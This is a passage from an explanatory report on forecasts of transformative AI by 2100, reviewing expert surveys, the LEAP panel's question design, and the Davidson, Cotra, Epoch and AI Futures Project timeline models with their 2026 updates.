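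(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here F(t) is the fitted probability that the event happens within t years.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can't always match all three of a researcher's answers. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that some of the curves fit badly. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The group's result barely changed, though, when he used curves that match every answer exactly.

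The average curve reaches 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labour. Adamczewski recomputed both curves and got 2110 for full automation, a small difference compared with the gap between the two events. His curves also give the approximate probability of each event by 2100.

| Event and method | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of all curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | just under 80% |
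| Full automation, mean of all curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | just under 50% |
| Both events pooled, median of all curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | just under 80% |

In the same survey, the probability AI researchers gave for machines outdoing people at everything this century was close to 80% when the question was about HLMI and below 50% when it was about full automation. Adamczewski found that the HLMI result has circulated far more widely, so most people who have heard of the survey probably know only the higher figure.

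The average probability for full automation by 2100 is just under 50%, but few researchers gave an answer near that figure either. When Adamczewski plotted the individual probabilities, he found one large cluster near zero and another of similar size near 100%, which average out to roughly the middle. Answers about HLMI also vary widely, but they don't split into two clusters.

The clusters explain the last row of the table. The mean includes every researcher's probability, so a minority who expect full automation in many centuries or never can keep it below 80% until 2843. The median doesn't depend on how far the minority's estimates are from the rest. Adamczewski chose the median for his own summary, with very low confidence that it was the better choice, and he recommends reporting the range of opinion beside it. For 2103, the middle half of the researchers gave probabilities from 25%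 to 100%. He couldn't use the geometric mean of odds because in nearly every year some of the fitted curves were too close to 0% or 100%.

Both dates were much earlier than in the 2022 survey, HLMI by 13 years and full automation by 48. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The larger list of venues doesn't explain the shift, because authors from the two original conferences gave almost the same HLMI date in 2023 as those from the added venues. Yet for the 32 narrow tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average. Researchers seem to have revised their general sense of where AI was heading much more than their expectations for particular tasks.

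### Why occupations come so much later than tasks

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation is between the answers of two different groups of researchers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that some participants forecast HLMI and others full automation, giving 1,714 and 774 usable answers respectively. Since participants were assigned to a question at random, the two groups should hold much the same views about AI, and the gap must come mainly from the questions. The gap exceeded sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

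Grace and colleagues suggest that the condition about disruptions to science, which only the HLMI question had, may have mattered, but rough arithmetic shows that it can't be the main reason for the gap. Suppose the two events are really the same, and the forecasts differ only because people forecasting full automation allowed for a disaster that ends AI research. The forecasts for 2051 are a little above 50% for HLMI and 20% for full automation, so the chance of such a disaster by then would have to be at least 60%. The forecasts for 2100 are about 80% and 50%, which implies a chance of about 40%. But the chance can't fall over time, because a disaster that happens by 2051 has also happened by 2100. Hardly anyone, moreover, thinks such a disaster is more likely than not within three decades.

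The order of the questions, which they also mention, is a more plausible explanation. Before forecasting full automation, respondents gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. They were then asked to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and many chose jobs in computing and mathematics, science or medicine. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. The HLMI question did not prompt respondents to think of a particular hard case.

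But the effect appears before respondents consider which occupation would be automated last. In the survey's chart of milestones, surgeon and AI researcher come after HLMI, although a machine that can do every task can do a surgeon's tasks. The word "occupation" itself seems to make respondents think of something harder to replace than a list of tasks, perhaps because it suggests responsibility for patients or the ability to handle unexpected cases. In a forum discussion of this survey, one LEAP report author thought it reasonable to dispute that occupations are just collections of tasks. Confusing feasibility with adoption would have a similar effect, because surgeons would keep their jobs for years after a machine could do them. The survey can't separate these explanations, which would take a version with questions about occupations but without the four examples or the question about which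 occupation would be automated last.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and extended that rate in a straight line. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because HLMI requires every area to reach human level. The slowest areas therefore matter most, and the median doesn't show how long those would take.

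### Asking for a date or for a probability

The other wording effect came from the random split between people who gave dates and people who gave probabilities. For HLMI, the curves of those who gave dates average 50% after 17 years. The curves of those who gave probabilities take 34 years, exactly twice as long. Grace and her co-authors had found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. The raw answers, before any curve-fitting, show it as well:

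| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | no question |
| Chance within 50 years | no question | 10% |

Among people who gave dates for full automation, the median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years away, in 2093, so at least half of them gave it at least a 50% chance by 2100. The combined result is below 50% partly because it includes the half of the sample that did not give dates, and partly because the mean gives weight to people who think full automation will never happen. The lower of the two headline forecasts therefore depends on how the question was worded and how the answers were averaged.

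The respondents who gave probabilities were also never asked about any year after 2063 for HLMI, or after 2073 for full automation. (The two limits differ because of a mistake in the 2016 survey, which AI Impacts kept for consistency.) Their probabilities for 2100 therefore come entirely from extending the gamma curve 27 or 37 years past the last year they were asked about. Unlike the XPT's forecasters, nobody in either half of the survey directly estimated the probability by 2100.

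Grace and colleagues conclude that if small changes in wording move the answers this much, even the average of thousands of answers is not an accurate guide. They cite a larger effect in an experiment by the XPT's organisers, where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of very unlikely events. Tiny probabilities are easy to shift this way because people rarely have a feel for the difference between one in a hundred and one in a million. Most forecasts of whether AI will arrive by 2100 are far from zero, and the known wording effects on them are smaller. But a swing from just under 80% to just under 50% is larger than the gap between superforecasters and experts on any forecast of AGI by 2100 in the XPT or LEAP.

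### What a researcher's background predicts

Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else, and in all three surveys they gave significantly earlier dates than those who had studied in North America. Grace and colleagues offer no explanation. The difference is unlikely to be chance, because the sample was large, with 624 people from Asia, 499 from Europe and 414 from North America. It is much smaller than the gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations.

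Seniority had no significant effect on the forecast date. Forecasts were similar for researchers with many citations and those with few, and for newcomers and veterans. These comparisons used only 208 to 229 people, split into four groups, so they could easily have missed a difference of a few years. Grace and colleagues also found no significant link between the date and most of the other characteristics they checked, including gender and whether someone worked in industry or at a university.

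A researcher's field seems to make little difference to their forecast, as far as anyone has measured. Researchers who published at the four venues added in 2023 cover a wider range of specialities than those from NeurIPS and ICML, yet the two groups' 50% dates differed by only about three months for HLMI and six years for full automation. In a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which AI Impacts includes in its table, 200 AI experts gave a 50% date of 2061 and 101 robotics experts gave 2065. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI and found no relevant link between people's choices and their dates, although the choices differed a lot between groups. For example, 46% of the AGI conference group chose copying a whole human brain in software, but none of the most-cited authors did.

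Walsh also surveyed 548 non-experts, whose 50% date was 2039, more than twenty years before the experts'. But laypeople don't always expect AI sooner than experts do. In spring 2026, LEAP's members of the public expected that models wouldn't manage eight-hour software tasks reliably until 2037, seven years after the date LEAP's experts gave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The two groups of laypeople may be very different.

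This leaves most of the disagreement among researchers unexplained, and many of them seem unaware how large it is. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much their views on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

### The 85% who did not answer

The survey's response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys suggests a rate of about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited. The sample could still be biased if the people who ignored the survey thought differently from those who took part. In a comment on Grace's summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected that researchers who see little danger in AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

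Grace and colleagues had tried to prevent this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, they offered $50 to one random group and nothing to another. The payment raised the response rate substantially, so they offered it to everyone. Of those who started the survey, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

They also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Since researchers who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates, a representative sample would probably have put HLMI slightly sooner. AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes the same point and adds that critics worry about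 a bias in the opposite direction.

Enthusiasts can't have distorted the result much either. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive. Even if all of them had given it a 100% chance of arriving by 2100, removing them would lower the average by less than two percentage points.

Missing sceptics are much harder to rule out. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who hadn't replied and got three answers, which tended to give early dates but were too few to support a conclusion. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents declined its survey because of their opinions, and doubts that the true share is so high. Public records show where people work and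 how often they are cited, but not what they think about 2100. If the 85% who didn't answer would have averaged 60% for HLMI by 2100, the figure for the whole profession would be about 63% instead of nearly 80%. Nothing suggests that they would have, but the checks can't rule it out.

The 2023 survey's answers are also three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but a year later its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one of its kind. Newer expert forecasts come mainly from LEAP, which also has a problem with question wording.

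### Forecasting what a panel will say

Forecasters disagree about whether AGI has arrived, or whether progress has been fast, even when looking at the same systems. LEAP's organisers therefore settle some questions by asking the panel again later. This lets them score the forecasts and reward accuracy, but it also means that forecasters answering these questions are predicting the panel's later judgement rather than AI progress itself.

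The problem came to light over a first-wave question in which Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures. They asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

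The share of experts expected to say that an event has happened is not the probability of that event, as Yarrow Bouchard argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. In Bouchard's example, forecasters are asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that an Icelandic volcano has erupted since the question was asked. A forecaster who thinks an eruption 51% likely might answer 100%, and one who thinks it 49% likely might answer 0%, because the volcanologists will all know whether it erupted.

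The pseudonymous blogger titotal worked through the arithmetic the following month. Take a panelist who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, but also expects a 20% chance that the panel will declare progress rapid when it wasn't. Her probability that the panel's most common choice will be "rapid" is then:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

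A forecaster who gives rapid AI progress a 23% chance might answer 36%, with the same view of AI, when asked to predict the share of panelists who will choose "rapid". If she expects 90% of them to choose it when progress is rapid and 20% when it is not, the average of those shares, weighted by the probability she gives each case, is 36%. This is her best answer under LEAP's scoring, which penalises the square of the error. If the penalty were proportional to the error itself, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

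Few people would do such sums in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said afterwards that he had misread it. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, some the chance that "rapid" would win the vote, and some its share of the votes, and nobody can now tell which answers are which. The institute corrected its report, which now accurately states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid", but the number is still hard to interpret.

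Ezra Karger, a researcher at the institute, defended the design. He told titotal that a question about the panel separates a stubborn individual's opinion from what informed people in general will conclude. He also pointed out that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. Titotal accepted that the error affected one question out of 18, but considered that question a key one. He suggested asking for the plain probability first, then adding a question about the panel for scoring.

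Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a great deal of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. With no option for less progress, panelists might treat "slow" as the minimum and shift all their answers upwards. A co-author of the report replied that "best matching" also covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The complaint is stronger for robots than for software, given how soon the panel later expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks.

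LEAP's 80% for AGI before 2100 also depends on a future vote of the panel. The question asks for a probability, which avoids the confusion with vote shares, but the panel could still judge wrongly. If a forecaster expects the panel to be wrong 10% of the time, whether or not AGI has arrived, she will answer 80% when she thinks AGI has an 87.5% chance of arriving before 2100, and 28% when she thinks the chance is 23%. Doubts about the panel's judgement therefore move answers towards 50%, making forecasters look less certain about AGI than they are.

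## Models that produce a probability for 2100

Unlike a survey respondent, someone who builds a model has to write down the assumptions behind their probability, so other people can change one and see how far the probability for 2100 moves. Three well-known models from 2020 to 2023 had central estimates for 2100 of 20%, 78% and 80%. Several of their assumptions are now out of date, so they are mainly of historical interest. A fourth model, published in December 2025 and updated during 2026, puts the most likely dates only a few years away, but some of its forecasts still extend towards 2100 and beyond.

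### Seventy years without success

The simplest of the four models ignores almost everything known about AI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort the field was spending and that it had not yet built AGI. The model estimates how likely that person should think AGI is in the years ahead. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

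Davidson started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a puzzle about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The model treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. It adds imaginary earlier trials, one success and v failures, to represent what a sensible person believed at the outset. The estimated chance of success next year is the share of successes among all trials so far, real and imaginary. That share is 1/(1 + v) for the first year of research and falls to 1/(1 + v + m) after m years without success.

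The chance that next year also fails is therefore (v + m)/(v + m + 1). For the year after that it is (v + m + 1)/(v + m + 2), and so on. When we multiply these fractions together for n years, each denominator cancels the next numerator, and very little is left:

P(no AGI in the next n years) = (v + m)/(v + m + n)

P(AGI within the next n years) = n/(v + m + n)

By the end of 2026 the field has gone 70 years without AGI, and 74 years remain until the end of 2100. If the first-year chance was 1/300, v is 299 and the probability of AGI by 2100 is 74/443, or about 17%. If the first-year chance was 1/100, v is 99 and the probability is 74/243, or about 30%.

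| Chance of success in the first year | v | AGI by 2100, given none by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3000 | 2,999 | 2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 17% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 30% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 38% |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1 | 51% |

Laplace's own version, in the last row, implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson considered that absurdly optimistic for an ambitious research project. He favoured first-year chances between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and thought anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50 was hard to defend.

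Nearly all the disagreement within this model is about how hard AGI should have looked in 1956. Seventy years without success matter much less, lowering an initial yearly chance of 1/300 only to 1/370.

Davidson chose the first-year chance by looking at comparable projects. Scientific fields have often reached ambitious goals, and he lists 11 cases, which took a median of 75 years. That median corresponds to a first-year chance of 1/76, but the list leaves out projects that never finished. Technologies that changed work as deeply as AGI would are rarer, perhaps fewer than one a century, which suggests a yearly chance below 1/100. Davidson calls all these arguments weak and says a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

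His own probability for 2100 was 20%, with a low estimate of 5% and a high estimate of 35%. He reached it by combining several versions of the rule. One counts calendar years as trials, another counts growth in the total work done by AI researchers, and a third counts growth in the computation used to train the largest systems. The last two raise the near-term forecast because Davidson expected both quantities to grow quickly, which would produce many trials in a few years. For AGI by 2036, calendar years gave 4%, researchers' work 8% and computation 15%. The central estimate also started with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible. These additions made little difference to the forecast for 2100. Counting only calendar years from 2020, with a first-year chance of 1/300, gives 18%.

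Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published the illustrated guide *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* in 2022. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong called the method useless, denying that a "first trial" is well defined, has a sensible probability or could have any bearing on later trials. Davidson's report contains an answer to part of this. A first-year chance of 1/300 is equivalent to even odds that the project succeeds within 299 years, by 2255, and people can argue about that guess without believing in trials. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of those from his simpler rule.

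The more serious weakness, which Davidson lists himself, is that the framework leaves out all evidence about how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are approaching it. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term forecasts too high, since the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. The omitted evidence now suggests that they are too low. The simple rule's probability for 2100 falls from 18% in 2020 to 17% in 2026 because six more years have passed without success, and AI's progress in those years doesn't affect it. Davidson meant his 20% as a starting point for people to update with other evidence, so anyone who quotes it as a current forecast has left out that update.

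### Compute needed and compute affordable

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 estimated what it would take to build transformative AI, which Davidson did not. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, traces the idea to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who compared computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second. Cotra instead estimated how much compute (the total number of arithmetic operations) it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and then when a developer could afford that much.

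The calculation compares the compute that training would need, which falls as algorithms become more efficient, with the compute a developer can buy, which grows as chips get cheaper and budgets get bigger. Suppose, for illustration, that training needs 10³² operations and the largest developer can afford 10²⁶, a gap of six powers of ten. If algorithms, chips and budgets together close half a power of ten a year, the developer can afford the training in 12 years. At a fifth of a power of ten a year, it takes 30.

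Nobody knows to within a few powers of ten how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, so Cotra used a probability distribution over the possible amounts. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that a developer could afford the required amount by then. According to Hadshar, it was about 8% for 2030, 46% for 2050 and 78% for 2100. The remaining 22% is the probability that the requirement is too large for any developer to meet this century.

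Strictly, this is the probability that the compute for TAI is affordable, and Cotra warned that TAI itself could come earlier or later. She expected the model's probabilities to be too high for the first few years, because developers would also need data, testing and regulatory approval. By about 2075 she expected them to be too low, because someone would probably have found an entirely different route to TAI, so her own probability for 2100 must have been somewhat above 78%. She was willing to use the output as a rough forecast only for dates 10 to 50 years ahead.

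Hadshar replaced Cotra's inputs for several trends with the median answers that superforecasters had given in the XPT. The probability fell to about 20% for 2050 and 61% for 2100, and the median date moved to around 2080. Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for how much compute a brain-like system needs, so the fall of 17 percentage points for 2100 comes entirely from slower forecast progress towards affording that compute.

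### The same comparison with scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, an interactive model released in May 2023, compares the same two quantities but estimates the requirement from scaling laws instead of the brain. Scaling laws are measured curves that relate an AI system's performance to the compute used to train it. The Direct Approach extends those curves to the point at which AI would match people at a transformative task. With Epoch's default inputs, which extrapolate past trends, the median date was 2036 and the probability of transformative AI by 2100 was 80%. Epoch described these outputs as an illustration of what trends imply, not as its staff's considered opinion.

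Hadshar repeated the input swap for this model and measured which inputs mattered. The table gives gains from algorithms as the factor by which training efficiency improves each year.

| | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on a training run | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6–4.5 times | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
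| Starting cost of the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Median year for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Growth in spending made the biggest difference, closely followed by progress in algorithms. The comparison isn't exact, because the ranges have different widths (80% for Epoch and 90% for the XPT) and Hadshar also gives a higher version of Epoch's range for algorithms. The XPT's question covered only efficiency at classifying images, while Epoch's input also covers language. Epoch could also use research that came out after the tournament closed.

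The gap between the probabilities from Epoch's inputs and the superforecasters' inputs shrinks from 32 percentage points for 2050 to 14 for 2100. Even slow growth adds up over 77 years, so people who disagree about the speed of a trend disagree much more about when transformative AI will arrive than about whether it will arrive this century. Faster growth still leaves a 20% chance that it won't arrive by 2100. With Epoch's inputs, the probability rises only ten points between 2050 and 2100, because the remaining scenarios need far more compute than anyone is likely to buy.

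The XPT's forecasters gave several reasons for expecting slow growth in training spending and algorithmic efficiency. In 2022 the cost of the largest training runs seemed to have stayed around $10 million for a few years. Some teams pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, and others to a shortage of text, which led one to predict that GPT-4 would be little bigger than DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Another suggestion was that companies had been spending to show off and would soon spend less. Training efficiency at image classification had improved 44-fold in seven years, but sceptics doubted that this rate could last. Forecasters who expected more spending cited competition between rich companies, rivalry between the United States and China, and the possibility that AI would pay for its own expansion.

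The 61% and 66% for 2100 rest on growth inputs that proved too slow within a few years of the tournament. A training run that costs $35 million in 2024 and grows by 11% a year, the top of the superforecasters' range, costs only about $65 million in 2030. By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated revenue at the frontier of the industry at around $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. Companies with that much income have no reason to stop at $65 million. The group also revisited Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model, which added AI's contribution to its own development and originally put AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with updated data the model's medians fall in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

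The model results differ from the superforecasters' own forecasts of transformative AI. With the superforecasters' inputs, Epoch's model gives a 53% probability by 2070, but in the follow-up survey the superforecasters gave only 3.8%. With the experts' inputs, the model gives 65%, while the experts gave 16% when asked directly. Hadshar cautions that XPT forecasters supplied only some of the inputs and never endorsed the rest of either model.

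Replacing Epoch's inputs with the superforecasters' lowers the model's 2070 probability by 23 percentage points, but the result is still 49 points above the probability the superforecasters gave directly. Most of their scepticism must therefore be about things the model assumes. A model of this type assumes that enough compute will produce transformative AI, and calling the result TAI in the survey's sense assumes that rapid economic growth will follow. People who doubt either step can accept every trend in the table above and still give a low probability.

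### A model built on what AI systems can already do

The AI Futures Project argued that by 2025 the performance of real systems had become better evidence of how much compute AGI would need than comparisons with the brain. Its model has three stages.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the original version, the model takes METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and extends the trend to the task length guessed to correspond to an automated coder. The model adjusts the trend because growth in chips, investment, energy or staff may slow, and because AI may speed up the research that improves it. The trend may also steepen without that speedup, since AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no finite limit on the length of task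 it could complete.

The second stage goes beyond writing code to what the group calls research taste, which means choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researcher and makes the rest of the staff unnecessary. In the third stage, AI improves itself. One milestone is AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group treats as AGI. The last milestone is superintelligence, which exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional.

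Few of the model's inputs come from data, and its builders describe the rest as intuitive guesses. Each forecaster gives a range for every input, and a computer runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. The distribution of the results gives a probability for each date.

Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, got a median of late 2030 for the automated coder and a 90th percentile of 2062, meaning that one run in ten took longer. He then adjusted the median by hand to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085, because his earlier model had contained mistakes and this one does not account separately for a shortage of training data.

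The median and the 90th percentile can be so far apart because growth in budgets and chip production eventually slows. A requirement ten times larger than expected delays transformative AI by a few years while both are growing fast, but can delay it by decades after growth slows. Runs that just miss the period of rapid growth therefore give much later dates than the rest.

Self-improvement widens the distribution further, because the forecast depends on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, twenty doublings take a little over three years. At 1.2 times as long, they take about 187 years. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves, and in 38% of his runs the doublings get faster. The full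 model also includes growth in compute, which shortens the slow cases considerably. A small disagreement about one input can therefore move a forecast of superintelligence from the 2030s to the next century.

### From January to November 2026

In January 2026, *AI 2027*'s lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had a median of December 2030 for AGI and Lifland had January 2035, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo's 2018 forecasts had implied a median of roughly 2070. Lifland's 2021 median for TAI was 2060, with about a two-thirds chance that it would arrive this century.

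The 90th percentiles that have circulated for superintelligence that January are 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2165 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's is hard to reconcile with the 6% chance of no AGI by 2050 that he gave on 30 December 2025. A 90th percentile of 2195 implies a 10% chance of no superintelligence by then, so at least four percentage points would have to come from futures in which AGI exists by 2050 but superintelligence still doesn't by 2195. The model can produce such futures, but Kokotajlo had just said that he was moving probability from slow self-improvement towards fast. The two dates look more like raw output from the model than either man's considered opinion, though Lifland's is easier to believe because he put his 90th percentile for automated coding alone at 2085.

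In spring, new evidence led AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) to move Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. By August the group was unhappy with relying on task lengths alone, because nobody could say what length corresponds to a fully automated programmer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to locate that milestone, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

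For the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the part of the uplift above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The estimate of current uplift is uncertain, since one METR study had found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. All three methods nevertheless gave similar dates.

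The group's considered forecasts for the automated coder in August, after weighing all three, were as follows.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters share a model, an office blog and most of their evidence. Their medians lie within 26 months of each other, but their 90th percentiles span 40 years. All three give at least a 90% probability of reaching this milestone by 2100. AGI and superintelligence come later in the model, so their 90th percentiles are later too.

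The model's forecast of how much AI would speed up AI development by November was too low. METR estimated that development at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI sped up development by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the set, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

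The group responded by keeping only the model runs in which AI had already sped up progress by 1.7 times. In these runs the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, or later when the group also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the update's authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028.

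The update does much less to settle the chance of arrival by 2100. A forecaster who gives 65% to the years before 2028 has 35% left, and those headline forecasts don't show whether all of it falls in the 2030s or 10 percentage points fall after 2100. Keeping only the runs with a large speed-up probably removes many of the slowest ones, because a long stall is less likely when AI is already accelerating research. That should make the 90th percentiles earlier, perhaps by decades for Lifland. But the selection only helps if the model is right about how a speed-up today leads to AGI later, and the group was still trying to work out why the model had been wrong.

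The evidence behind the revision is also hard for outsiders to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company then removed the most important data from their report as proprietary. Cotra, whose 2020 model had a median of 2050, now works at METR. She said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

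In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes the trend on different grounds. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied. Naam's data concern the length of tasks and METR's estimate concerns the overall pace of research, so both could be accurate. AI might speed up a laboratory considerably while people still break the work into small pieces for it. If so, full automation could be further away than the speed-up suggests.

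Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger sympathetic to the update, thought it went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that people were treating a possibility as the default. These disputes have little bearing on 2100, because even if Naam is right and the dates slip by ten years, more than six decades of the century would remain.

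### What could delay arrival past 2100

For anyone who accepts a median date in the next decade or two, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 depends on what could delay it for another 74 years.

None of the four models has an input for the possibility of a catastrophe that ends the research, so their forecasts all assume that it won't happen.

A deliberate halt could also delay transformative AI. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and its November forecasts assume no substantial slowdown. The same forecasters are calling for a pause followed by an international agreement, which would make those assumptions false. A pause of a few years would invalidate a forecast for 2027 but barely change one for 2100. To delay arrival past the end of the century, governments would have to keep restrictions in place for more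 than seventy years, while cheaper chips and better algorithms made them easier to break.

AI research might also be missing an essential idea. Kokotajlo considers it plausible that current systems lack people's ability to keep learning from experience and to learn from far less data. He thinks researchers may close both gaps within a few years, or that AI could automate its own research without closing either. Davidson accounts for the same concern more crudely, by assigning a 10–20% probability, chosen by intuition, to AGI being impossible. A missing idea would matter to a forecast for 2100 only if it stayed missing for a very long time, even with AI helping and many more researchers looking for it than in the past.

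Limits on compute and missing ideas can combine to delay transformative AI. Limited energy, chip factories and investors' patience can slow the growth of training runs, leaving further progress to come from algorithms alone. In the hypothetical example above, a gap of six powers of ten closes in 12 years at the fast rate. If growth falls to a twentieth of a power of ten a year after the first six years, the second half of the gap takes another 60 years to close. This is why the compute models leave about a fifth of their probability beyond 2100 even with optimistic inputs.

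Finally, the model itself may be wrong. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its April model did, mostly because the builders had corrected how they treated AI's contribution to research. They say these corrections changed their views more than the new evidence did. The following November, the model turned out to have underestimated the speed-up from AI. Both errors concerned events a few years away, and the group says it would never confidently extend its main trend for thirty years, although some runs of the model cover that long or longer.

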